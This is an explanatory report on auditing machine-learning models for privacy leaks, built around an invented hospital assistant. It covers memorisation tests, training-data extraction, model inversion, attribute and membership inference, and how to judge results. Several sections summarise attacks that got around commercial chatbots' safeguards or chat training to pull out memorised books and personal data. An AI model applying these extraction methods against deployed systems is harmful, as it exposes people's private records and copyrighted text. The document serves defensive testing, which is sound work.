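Prompts can also supply the text being tested for. A chatbot that obeys a request to repeat a sentence will do so whether or not the sentence was in its training data. A more sophisticated method searches for a prompt that makes the model output a chosen text, and counts the text as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the text. Using this method, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues got a Llama 2 model to produce a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also got it to produce a remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson, which it could not have memorised because he made it in 2026, years after the model was trained.

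The remedy is a negative control, which means running the identical procedure on texts that the model has never seen. The researchers turn this into a formal test. Each training passage gets a score, such as its probability $p$, and so does each of $N$ comparable control passages. For a training passage with score $s$, the testers calculate

$$\hat p = \frac{1+\text{number of controls scoring at least } s}{N+1}.$$

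Suppose the hospital scores one passage from each of its 1,000 remaining held-out letters, and nine score at least as high as a given training passage. Then $\hat p$ is 10/1,001, or about 1%, and the testers can claim, with a 1% risk of error, that the model memorised that passage. If they test 1,000 training letters at this level, about ten will pass by chance even if the model has memorised none of them. The 1% risk also holds only if the controls are well matched, as in membership inference.

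Many discharge letters end with the same paragraph about wound care. A model that repeats it reveals nothing about a patient, even if 50 tokens match, so testers should leave out passages that appear in several patients' letters. Other matches come from medical knowledge, since a letter that mentions type 2 diabetes will often go on to mention metformin. Testers can measure how often this happens using letters held out of training. The model may also reproduce a national guideline from its pre-training data. To check, testers can give the original base model the same prompt. If it produces the passage too, the text probably didn't come from the hospital's letters.

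A model can memorise a passage that no attacker could extract by ordinary prompting. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 on *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in its training data, and used a newer book by the same author as a control. In the 70-billion-parameter model, passages making up 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* had a higher probability than any newly written passage in the control, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. Some of the memorised passages had probabilities around $10^{-21}$, so extracting one at a thousand attempts a second would take more than twice the age of the universe. The hospital should report both percentages, because a better attack might reach the larger one.

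### Searching for unknown text

An attacker who has none of the training text has to generate output and work out which parts came from the training data. The researchers who attacked GPT-2 checked suspicious outputs by hand, mostly with web searches, which is too slow for millions of passages.

Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) automated the check in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*. They merged four large public training datasets into a 9-terabyte collection as a stand-in for the secret training data of commercial models. They counted a passage as extracted if at least 50 consecutive tokens appeared exactly in the collection. This undercounts leaks because commercial models also train on text outside the collection.

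The researchers first prompted nine open models with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia and generated a billion tokens from each. Between 0.09% and 1.4% of each model's tokens belonged to memorised passages. This share can mislead because a model may repeat the same passage many times. The share was nearly twice as large for RedPajama, with 7 billion parameters, as for LLaMA, with 65 billion, but RedPajama output slightly fewer distinct memorised passages.

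The same prompts extracted almost nothing from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. Only 0.02% of its output matched the collection, compared with 0.85% for a similar OpenAI model without chat training. Two further attacks showed that the chat training was hiding memorised text. One disrupted the model's conversational behaviour and yielded 27,171 distinct training passages for $200 worth of queries. An automated scan found phone numbers or email addresses in about 9.5% of 15,309 outputs, although such scans make mistakes. OpenAI has since blocked that method. On Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the attack cost $113 and found text from only 23 documents.

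For the other attack, Nasr and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 1,000 short examples through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, at a cost of $3 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and $30 for GPT-4. The share of answers containing memorised text rose from 0.3% to 24% for GPT-3.5 and from 1% to 20% for GPT-4. None of the passages they counted came from the fine-tuning examples. The experiments date from late 2023 and early 2024, so the percentages are historical, but they are a good reason not to conclude that a chatbot has memorised little because it rarely recites training text.

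The hospital can check for extracted text more easily than a thief could because it has the training letters and can search for them directly. In the third stage of its plan, the testers generate 518,400 letters, about 259 million tokens, and look for any run of 50 tokens that also appears in one of the 40,000 training letters. They should count the patients affected rather than the matches, and run the same search for the held-out letters. A thief would have to guess which generated letters were real, for instance by comparing the probabilities that the fine-tuned model and the public base model give to each one.

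### Whole books from commercial models

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues) reports attempts to extract the first Harry Potter novel from four commercial models. The researchers recovered nearly the whole book from one model and only part of the first chapter from another. They gave each model a short piece of a book's opening, usually the first sentence or two, and asked it to continue. If the reply was close enough to the original, they kept asking for more until the model refused, the book ended or the budget ran out. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied straight away, but the researchers had to get round the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

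Their scoring rule was strict. Software looked for matching blocks of text in the right order, joined blocks separated by only a few words, and discarded anything shorter than 100 words. These are the results for the first Harry Potter novel, with the cost of the continuation requests:

| Model | Share of the book extracted | Longest near-exact passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
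| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The table can't be used to rank the models by how much they had memorised, because the researchers used different settings for each. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but it produced more text when the researchers restarted from the beginning of each chapter and retried after refusals.

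The researchers tried 13 books, mainly ones that an open model was already known to have memorised heavily, and in most experiments they recovered 10% or less of the book. They obtained almost the whole text of four books, all from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two of these were out of copyright. Famous novels also appear online in many copies, quotations and editions, so these results are weak evidence of whether a private document that the developer used once could be extracted.

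Newer models have since replaced all four. Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface by late November 2025, although the procedure still worked on some of the systems in December. Comparable public tests of the current models are hard to find, and the old percentages can't be used instead, because newer models may have better safeguards but may also have memorised more. An organisation that depends on a commercial model has to run its own test, with the provider's permission.

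A failed extraction proves little about whether a text was in the training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes an attempt to extract the novel *Sandman Slim*, which was in Llama's training data. Prompting the model with openings of various lengths produced plausible prose but nothing close to the book.

The same work distinguishes extraction, where someone tries to get training data out, from regurgitation, where it comes out unintentionally. Researchers have rarely studied how often regurgitation happens. It may be the more common problem for the hospital, since a doctor could receive a draft containing another patient's history without asking for it. The testers can measure how often this happens by giving the assistant the ward notes for the held-out letters, as a doctor would, and searching the drafts for text from other patients' training letters.

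### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning data is much easier to extract than pre-training data, just as its membership is easier to infer. SAFR AI's *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs* describes fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 passages, about 660 pages. For each passage, the researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens, generated 20 continuations and chose the one whose loss had fallen most compared with the base model. The chosen continuation was exactly right for about one passage in seven after two training epochs, half after three and nine in ten after four.

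The researchers also considered an attacker who knows only a patient's name and targets a model that a hospital has fine-tuned on records headed with names. To imitate this, they gave the models only the first two tokens of each passage. For 13.6% of the passages, a fine-tuned Llama 2 chat model then had a probability above 0.1 of generating the 50-token continuation. By the formula for repeated attempts, seven tries at such a passage have a more than even chance of producing the continuation at least once.

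The invented hospital has 40 times as many documents, and its engineers removed most names, so its rates could be much lower. The number of training passes is probably the most important thing to find out. If the engineers saved a copy of the model after each pass, the testers can run the same extraction test on every copy and see when leakage rises sharply. The selection step requires probabilities from both models, which the chat window doesn't provide, so a staff member using it would have to judge the 20 continuations by eye. The former contractor, who has a copy of the weights, would not have to.

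Fine-tuning can also bring out text that a model memorised earlier, though researchers disagree about how much. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used Haruki Murakami's novels to fine-tune GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 other books and generated 100 versions of each passage. By their measure, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book.

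*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) argues that this measure is invalid. The measure counts any run of five matching words, pools the matches from all the attempts, and credits them wherever they occur in the book. Five-word runs such as "two cups on the table" turn up by chance. A summary that lists the characters and events in order can also lead a capable model to the author's wording. Liu and colleagues removed five-word phrases that appeared in both the summary and the output, but that doesn't stop a model from rearranging shorter pieces. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the measure gave 20–51% although no single output matched its own passage for more than 20 words. Cooper also points out that the researchers never ran the full procedure on books published after the models' training.

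A control experiment in the study supports the objection. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on machine-written stories and described the resulting extraction from *The Handmaid's Tale* as minimal, yet it scored 19.4% on their measure. Because minimal extraction can score 19.4%, the higher scores are also hard to interpret.

Even so, some of the evidence holds up. The current version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* breaks the matches down by length. In the tests on authors other than the one used for fine-tuning, 76.6% of the matched words came from runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% from runs of 50 or more. But for *Coraline*, runs of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of the book in GPT-4o, and the longest passage from any book exceeded 460 words. Chance can't plausibly explain matches of that length, and Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine. It is reasonable to conclude that fine-tuning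 does expose memorised books, much as it did for Nasr and colleagues, but that the headline percentage is unreliable. Cooper is not neutral, having co-written several of the other extraction studies that use the stricter standard, including the one on the four commercial models.

### Images and diffusion models

Most image generators are diffusion models. During training, the developer adds noise to pictures and the model learns to remove it, so that it can later turn pure noise into a new picture. In 2023 Carlini and others showed that diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion, can regenerate individual training images. They also covered part of an image and had the model fill it in. The models restored training images more faithfully than images that were not in the training data, according to *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (Wang and Asokan, 2026).

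Testers of an image model need a measure of similarity instead of 50 matching tokens, and the threshold is harder to choose because two healthy chest X-rays from different people can look almost identical. One solution is to generate many images from the description attached to a training image, then measure how close each result is to the nearest training image and to the nearest held-out image. If the model has memorised nothing, neither group should be consistently closer. Testers should also check the closest pairs by eye, because a simple pixel comparison can miss a copy that differs in brightness.

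Some newer language models also work by diffusion, starting with a text full of gaps and filling in several words at a time, anywhere in the text. The formula for repeated attempts still applies. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) defines $p$ as the product of the probabilities of recovering each token at the step where the model fills it in. But the usual test, which gives the model the opening of a text, covers only one way of prompting such a model.

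Wang and Asokan tested two diffusion language models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, after fine-tuning each on 10,000 texts for five passes. They showed the models 50 tokens out of every 100. They extracted up to three times as many passages word for word when they revealed the first 25 and last 25 tokens as when they revealed the first 50. A test that reveals only the openings of passages would therefore seriously underestimate how much text can be extracted.

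The researchers also considered an attacker with a censored copy of the training data, perhaps from a court release, in which email addresses and phone numbers are blacked out. Asking the models to fill in the blanks recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as many of these details as prompting with the text before each one. LLaDA recovered 40.5% of the email addresses, while a conventional model of similar size recovered 35.9% using greedy decoding and only the preceding text. The conventional model did better when the attacker generated several candidates and used the text after the gap to choose between them. A hospital that trains a model of either kind on complete letters and later shares censored versions for research should test for this attack.

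### What developers publish about memorisation

Developers of several large models have published extraction rates in their release reports. Hayes and colleagues list Google's PaLM 2, Gemini and Gemma and Meta's Llama among these models. The reports mostly use the test that gives the model a known opening and makes a single greedy attempt. The results help a developer track its own models over time if the test stays the same, but they are a poor measure of what a persistent user could extract. The comparison of Pythia with GPT-Neo suggests that they can also mislead a customer choosing between two models.

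Companies can also mean something narrower by "storing" text than what the tests measure. In 2023 OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from". The experiments on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o demonstrated that a model can produce long passages of a book from its weights without containing a readable file of it.

To interpret a published extraction rate, a customer can ask the developer for the kind of text tested, the lengths of the opening and the continuation, the sampling settings, the number of attempts, the rule for counting near-copies and the rate on unseen text. Personal data needs a separate rate, because an average over billions of web pages can hide a few hundred leaked phone numbers. Even a complete report on the hospital's base model would not cover the discharge letters, because the model's developer never had them.

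## Testing whether facts about a person can be reconstructed

A model that recognises faces or predicts drug doses never outputs its training records, but an attacker may still be able to work out a person's face or diagnosis from its answers. The main difficulty for testers is that a correct reconstruction does not prove a leak, because the attacker might have got the same result from public photographs or medical statistics.

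### Reconstructing a face

Training adjusts a model's weights to fit the photographs, whereas model inversion keeps the weights fixed and adjusts a picture. Fredrikson and colleagues did this to models trained on seven photographs of each of 40 people:

1. Start with a blank image.
2. Get the model's confidence that the image shows the chosen person.
3. Calculate how a change in each pixel would affect that confidence.
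4. Shift all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeat until it stops rising.

As a formula, each round is

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda\,\nabla f_{\text{name}}(x)$$

where $x$ is the image, $f_{\text{name}}$ is the model's confidence in the chosen name and $\lambda$ is the size of the step. The attack took 1.4 seconds on the simplest model. On a network with an extra layer it took 21 minutes and produced a fainter face.

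Those times are for an attacker who can read the weights. Someone who only receives confidence scores has to estimate step 3 by changing the pixels one at a time, which takes about 20,000 queries per round for an image of 10,304 pixels. Fredrikson and colleagues could invert the simplest model in about a minute this way, but estimated that the more complex ones would take 50 to 80 days.

According to *The Secret Revealer*, which introduced the method that most later attacks build on, earlier attempts to invert neural networks had not produced convincing results. Many images that look nothing like a face can still get a high confidence score. The newer attacks avoid these by using a generator, a model that turns a short list of numbers $w$ into a realistic picture $G(w)$. The attacker trains the generator on public photographs of other people and then searches for the best list:

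$$w^* = \arg\min_w\,\bigl[-\log P(y \mid G(w)) + \lambda L_{\text{prior}}(w)\bigr]$$

Here $P(y \mid G(w))$ is the target model's confidence that the picture shows person $y$, and $L_{\text{prior}}$ is a penalty for pictures unlike the public ones.

The attacker gets a sharp, convincing face even if the target model has memorised nothing, because the realistic detail comes from the public photographs. When a category covers many people, the face is at best that of a typical member, and even when it covers only one person, the face may be someone else's.

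### Checking that it is the right face

Researchers usually score these attacks with a second face-recognition model trained on the same private photographs. A reconstruction counts as a success if the second model also identifies it as the target. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) found that this greatly overstates success, because an image that fools one model often fools another trained for the same task. In one experiment, the second model accepted 89% of reconstructions that did not look like the target, but fewer than 1% of ordinary photographs of strangers.

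Ho and colleagues then re-scored 27 attack set-ups with Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose Google model, which compared each reconstruction with real photographs of the target. Some of the attacks had reported success rates above 90%, but none reached 80% on the new measure. One widely used attack fell from 91% to 28%. Another, whose generator was trained on faces in works of art, fell from 72.5% to 1.6%. Gemini wrongly matched about 4% of real photographs of different people, so a score of 1.6% is not evidence of a leak.

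Standard tests can also miss leaks. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, attacked 13 models with the usual settings and then adapted the attack to each one. On one collection of faces, adapting the attack raised the measured success rate for 12 of the 13 models, by factors of 1.16 to 6.59. Some of the largest increases were for defences with the strongest reported privacy. The attacks were scored by the kind of second model that Ho and colleagues criticise, so some of the extra successes may be false. But the choice of second model can shift a score in either direction. When Smith and colleagues re-scored the same images with a differently trained one, the success rate rose from 43% to 90% for one model and fell from 82% to 46% for an undefended model.

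Success rates from this research are therefore weak evidence about a particular face-recognition door lock. Its owner would learn more by repeating the line-up test that Fredrikson and colleagues used. They showed crowd workers a reconstruction next to five photographs and let them answer that the person was not there, which was sometimes true. Guessing gives the right answer about one time in six. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, also recommends measuring whether an image identifies the person. High pixel similarity may come mostly from the background, and a poor likeness can still be recognisable.

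### Attribute inference and population statistics

In attribute inference, the attacker tries each possible value of an unknown fact about a person and keeps the one that best fits what the attacker knows of the outcome. *Black-box Model Inversion Attribute Inference Attacks on Classification Models* (2020) treats this as a separate form of model inversion.

Accuracy is a poor measure of such an attack. In the survey that asked about pornography, 82% of people had answered no, so always guessing "no" would be right 82% of the time. The white-box attack by Fredrikson and colleagues was right only 80.3% of the time. It identified only 0.7% of the people who had answered yes, or roughly 20 out of 2,900, but it produced no false positives, so the breach was serious for those 20 people.

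Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, raised the central objection to this research. If an attacker can guess a patient's ethnicity equally well from general statistics, the model has not leaked anything. They tested earlier attacks on census and hospital data and found that none beat imputation, which fills in missing values from patterns in other records. In three of four comparisons, most of the attacks did worse than always guessing the most common value.

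They then tried a more realistic task. From 10,000 Texas hospital patients, the attacker had to pick the 100 most likely to be Hispanic, as about 28% of the patients were. The attacker also had some complete records of other patients. The table gives the share of the 100 picks that were correct:

| Method | 5,000 other records | 500 other records | 50 other records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, without the model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
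| Imputation plus queries to the model | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Imputation plus the model's weights | 64% | 51% | 50% |

With 5,000 records, access to the model made no difference beyond the margin of error. With 50 records, an attacker who could read the weights guessed correctly about twice as often as one without access to the model. Attackers who could only query the model rarely had a clear advantage.

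Even the gain from the weights was not necessarily a leak about the people in the training data. Jayaraman and Evans concluded that the model was revealing patterns in the population, and that their attacks were about as risky for people outside the training set as for those in it. Retraining the model without the most exposed patients did little to weaken the attack. Fredrikson and colleagues found the opposite with decision trees trained on random halves of their survey data. The attack's precision was up to 70 percentage points higher for people in the training half. One of the surveys had only 332 usable responses, so individuals probably stood out far more than they would in a network trained on 50,000 records.

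Researchers disagree about whether only leaks about people in the training data matter. Jayaraman and Evans cite Graham Cormode, who argued that a model creates a privacy risk whenever it lets someone guess a person's secrets more accurately, whether or not that person was in the training data. A tester can allow for both views by measuring the general gain in guessing accuracy separately from the extra gain for people in the training data.

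### A comparison model for the hospital

To measure the effect of training on a person's data, testers need a comparison model that did not train on it. Suppose the invented hospital wants to know whether its letter assistant gives away alcohol dependence. The testers choose 5,000 patients from the training letters, 500 of whom have the diagnosis. They fine-tune a second model without any letters about these patients. Then they give both models the details that a colleague might know about each patient, and flag the 400 patients for whom each model considers the diagnosis most likely. A simple statistical program, trained on other patients' letters, also picks 400. The results might be:

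| Method | Correct out of 400 | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Picking at random | 40 | 10% |
| Statistics from other patients' letters | 120 | 30% |
| Model fine-tuned without these patients | 160 | 40% |
| The hospital's model | 220 | 55% |

The rise from 30% to 40% comes from what the assistant has learned about patients in general, which could also affect people who have never been to this hospital. The rise from 40% to 55% comes from training on these patients' letters. If the hospital reported only that the attack was right 55% of the time, readers would overestimate how much its model had memorised.

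The 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. With only 40 flagged patients, the margin would have been about 22 points, and the testers could not have distinguished the difference from chance. The second model also trained on fewer letters, which might make it slightly worse at everything. The 64 shadow models from the membership test avoid this problem because they all trained on the same amount of data.

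### Tests on models of health records

Researchers from MIT and other institutions developed a set of tests for medical models in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*. They applied the tests to EHRMamba2, which reads a patient's history as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests and predicts the next codes. It was trained on a public hospital dataset, so the researchers could compare its output with the real records.

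The researchers simulated attackers who knew nothing about the patient, knew the patient's age, or knew the first 10, 20 or 50 codes in the record. They chose diagnoses that carry a stigma and removed directly related codes from the prompt. They generated many continuations for each patient and flagged the patient if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of them.

| Type of diagnosis | Patients who have it | Flagged from age alone | Flagged from 10 codes | Flagged from 50 codes | Correct, from 50 codes |
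|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 5% | 0 | 6 | 23 | 41% |
| Substance abuse | 7% | 0 | 49 | 162 | 58% |
| Mental health | 6% | 0 | 8 | 202 | 72% |

Some of these correct predictions were ordinary medical reasoning. For example, the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, as a doctor might. A more suspicious prediction came from a prompt about a 48-year-old with a history of falls who had gone to the emergency department and left soon afterwards. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of the continuations.

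To find out whether such a prediction came from one patient's record, the researchers changed only the age in the prompt. If a small change in age makes the prediction much weaker, the model has probably memorised an individual. In the two cases described in detail, one of hepatitis C and one of alcohol abuse, patients of similar ages got similar predictions, which suggests general knowledge. This check takes few resources because it needs no second model, but it can miss memorisation that depends on details other than age. A comparison model is more reliable when the testers have the resources for one.

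Besides patients with rare conditions, the researchers singled out those over 85, about 5% of the dataset, because they are also easier to identify. To test the effect of rarity, they prompted the model with an age and a diagnosis or procedure that occurred only once in the training data. Two results worried them, but in both the rare code was itself a psychiatric or dependence diagnosis, so the prompt already contained most of the sensitive information. The model leaked little overall, and a membership test on 10,000 records found no significant difference between patients in the training data and others.

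The records the model reproduced most closely were short runs of routine laboratory tests, mostly with normal results, which the researchers consider much less harmful to leak than a single sensitive diagnosis. One of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, argues in the MIT News article *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI* that an attack carries very little risk if it requires the dates and values of a dozen laboratory tests, because anyone who has those has little need for the model. This is true of most outsiders but less true of hospital staff, who may see a patient's blood results but not the psychiatric file.

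### An attacker who knows every record but one

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, studied the most extreme case. Their attacker has the model's weights and every training record except one, knows how the developer trained the model, and tries to reconstruct the missing record.

For simple models this can be a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a model predicts the same length of stay for everyone, the average of its five training patients, and that average is 6 days. An attacker who knows that the other four stayed 3, 4, 5 and 8 days can work out that the fifth stayed 10. Balle and colleagues proved that something similar works for linear and logistic regression, two standard statistical models. When training has reached the lowest possible loss, the pulls of all the records on the weights cancel out, so the pull of the missing record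 $z$ must equal the sum of the others with the sign reversed:

$$\nabla_\theta\, c(z,\theta) = -\sum_{z' \in D_-} \nabla_\theta\, c(z',\theta)$$

where $c$ is the loss, $\theta$ the weights and $D_-$ the known records. For models with an intercept (a constant term), as most have, solving these equations recovers the missing record exactly. Overfitting makes no difference.

Neural networks have no such formula, so Balle and colleagues trained thousands of small image classifiers, each on the images the attacker already knew plus a different extra one. They then trained another network to reconstruct the extra image from a classifier's weights. On small colour photographs, the average reconstruction error was 0.0049, against 0.0291 for the most similar image the attacker already had, so the attack had recovered something new. It also worked when the training set contained 50,000 other photographs,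 and when the attacker could see only the classifier's output scores.

The attack failed when the attacker didn't know the random starting weights. In tests on handwritten digits, the average error was then three times that of the closest known image, and training 5 million classifiers did not help. A developer who fine-tunes a public model loses this protection because anyone can download the starting weights. The hospital is in this position, but the attack is far from practical against its assistant. Attacking the photograph classifiers, which had about 55,000 weights, required a reconstruction network with 226 million weights, and the assistant has 8 billion.

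Hardly any real attacker knows this much. The closest case might be a clinic that contributed 40 of the 41 patients in a rare-disease study. Balle and colleagues use the scenario as a worst case for designing defences, because a model that resists this attacker will also resist weaker ones. Differential privacy is built on the same assumption and limits how well even this attacker can reconstruct a record. A tester can use the attack to measure how much a small model could reveal, but should not report its success rate as the likelihood of a real attack.

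## Judging the results and writing the report

An attack test produces counts, such as the number of letters extracted or patients flagged. Before the hospital opens the letter assistant to patients, it has to use those counts to estimate how many people a particular attacker could harm and how far off that estimate could be.

### When a test finds nothing

Suppose the testers pick 3,000 of the hospital's 40,000 training letters at random, try to extract each one and get none. The model may still leak letters that they didn't pick. If a share $p$ of all the letters would leak, the chance that a random sample of $n$ letters contains none of them is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence:

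$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet had a serious complication with an operation. With no leaks in 3,000 letters, the limit is 0.1%, so up to about 40 of the 40,000 letters could still contain leaks. With none in the 500 letters in the first stage of the hospital's plan, the limit is 0.6%, or 240 letters. A single leak among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%, or 63 letters.

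The limit holds only for the attack that the testers ran, with the same number of attempts. Six failed requests per letter give no limit for a colleague who makes 6,000 requests about one neighbour. The sample must also be random, because a sample of 3,000 routine cataract letters wouldn't show the risk to the rare-disease patients. Testers who can read the weights don't need to sample, because they can calculate the extraction probability of each of the 40,000 letters, but a better prompt might still extract more.

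Membership tests also produce false alarms, which can hide a small leak. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand. Among 1,000 training records, it would flag about one by chance, so two or three flags would not stand out. Four or more would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so the testers could treat four as evidence of a leak. The test's detection limit is almost seven letters in a thousand, or about 270 of the hospital's 40,000, because the model would have to expose that many before the testers could count on seeing four flags.

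Brännvall and colleagues want testers to establish this limit, along with the test's bias and uncertainty, by trying the method on cases with a known answer. EU rules already require makers of diagnostic kits to do something similar. The hospital could do this with canaries. Suppose it plants 100 at the next fine-tuning, 50 of them once each and 50 four times each, and the test finds 45 of the repeated ones but only five of the single ones. Finding no leak among the real letters would then be weak evidence that the model doesn't leak text that appears only once.

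Test results also depend on the choice of attack. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) finds that attacks differ from one another and that randomness affects their results, and it proposes combining several attacks to make a stronger one. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (2025) proves that in some simple settings no attack can succeed without many more comparison records than the developer used for training. The proof concerns estimating averages, not language models. It is still a reason to give testers as much comparison data as possible, since a test that fails with 1,000 similar letters might succeed with 100,000.

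### Averages and the most exposed records

Even the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is an average over all records, so it can be low when a model completely exposes one person. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates this with an absurd "defence" that reveals only whether one particular person was in the training data. With 40,000 training records, this raises the true-positive rate by just 0.0025 percentage points, so the defence passes any test based on that average.

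Real models show the same pattern to a lesser degree. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 image classifiers, each trained on a random half of the CIFAR-10 photographs, to measure each photograph's risk separately. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) detected photographs used in training about 4% of the time on average, but it detected the most exposed photograph 99.9% of the time. The most exposed images had wrong labels or showed something unusual, such as a boat on land.

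Few people can train 20,000 models, so Aerni and colleagues developed a method that needs far fewer. They tested it on five defences whose makers or users believed they protected privacy, training 64 models for each. They planted 500 canaries designed to be as vulnerable as the most exposed real records, put each one into a random half of the training sets, and left the other 49,500 photographs in all of them. Each model in turn was the target, with the other 63 as shadow models. This gave 32,000 guesses per defence, enough to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

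The canaries had to suit the defence. Wrongly labelled images worked against most of them, but methods that learn without labels ignore a wrong label, so there the researchers used pictures from a different collection. They also changed the attack where a defence interfered with it. HAMP scrambles the model's confidence scores, for example, so they looked only at whether the model classified 18 altered copies of each image correctly. These are the shares of members identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

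| Training method | Test accuracy | Standard attack, average image | Fitted attack, canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94% | 13.4% | 100% |
| HAMP: scrambles confidence scores | 88% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss: keeps the training loss above a floor | 89% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA: learns each image's label from models that never trained on it | 93% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Data-free distillation: trains the final model on artificial images | 92% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
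| Self-supervised learning (SimCLR version): learns mostly from unlabelled images | 88% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Differentially private training, medium accuracy | 88% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Differentially private training, high accuracy | 91% | 2.2% | 9.5% |

Data-free distillation had the lowest average rate of the five defences but one of the highest worst-case rates. SELENA failed when a wrongly labelled image had a near-copy in the training data. It labelled the near-copy using models that had never trained on it, but some of those models had trained on the wrongly labelled image and passed on its label. Medical histories copied between letters could cause a similar problem if the hospital used SELENA. Differentially private training did best, although its settings were too weak to give a meaningful formal guarantee. But when the researchers raised its accuracy to almost 92%, its worst-case rate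 rose to 63.2%.

The last two columns come from tests on different records and, for some defences, with different attacks. For RelaxLoss, SELENA and data-free distillation the attack was the same, so the whole increase came from testing records that were more vulnerable. The figure for self-supervised learning applies to an attacker who can read part of the model's weights. All the results come from one collection of small photographs, so the percentages cannot be applied to discharge letters.

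*Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) confirms the general finding on newer patient data work. The study trained 200 models on random halves of each of seven medical datasets, including X-rays, heart traces and emergency records. Across all records, attacks did little better than guessing, but they succeeded almost every time against a few patients. Larger models exposed more people. On a set of skin images, no records had an AUC of at least 0.95 with the smallest model, but one in ten did with the largest. AUC here is the chance that a model trained on a record gives it a higher score than a model that was not.

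Small groups were often at greater risk. In the emergency data, patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most exposed 1% of records as in the whole dataset. Knolle and colleagues conclude that testers should report results for each patient. Most of their models were small, with about 1.5 million parameters, and repeating the measurement on a model with 8 billion would take a great deal of computation.

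Per-record scores may also be somewhat too high. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, point out that shadow models trained on halves of one fixed collection resemble each other more than models trained on fresh data would. Their scores therefore vary too little, which makes members and non-members look easier to separate than they are. The simplest correction doubles the variance, which lowers an AUC of 0.95 to about 0.88. It can overcorrect, because some of the variation comes from randomness in training rather than the choice of records. The hospital's 64 shadow models also train on halves, so its testers should report the figures with and without the correction.

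Jälkö and colleagues found another problem with pooled results. If testers use one threshold for all records, the false-positive rate may be 0.1% overall but much higher for some records. The offline version of LiRA avoids this.

### How low is low enough?

The simplest acceptance rule is a fixed limit. Aerni and colleagues consider a defence unsuitable for critical applications if attackers can identify more than half of the most vulnerable records at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but they don't propose a safe level. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* uses a different kind of limit, under which a model fails if a prompt that shows someone's data was used in training also uniquely identifies that person, for instance by naming a diagnosis that only one patient has.

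A fixed limit has to specify the attacker. Suppose the hospital decides that no letter may have more than a 0.1% chance of being extracted in a month of requests from one staff account. With 6,000 requests, each attempt can have at most a one-in-six-million chance of succeeding. For a letter at that limit, a thief who can generate 518,400 letters a day from a stolen copy of the model would have a better than 90% chance of extracting it within a month. The hospital would need a much stricter limit for the weights, or would have to rely on keeping them secure.

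*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) argues that membership inference is a weak threat under realistic conditions, and that using it to set limits leads developers to sacrifice accuracy for unnecessary protection. This may be true for a general hospital but is less convincing for a cancer clinic, so the limit should be stricter where membership itself is sensitive.

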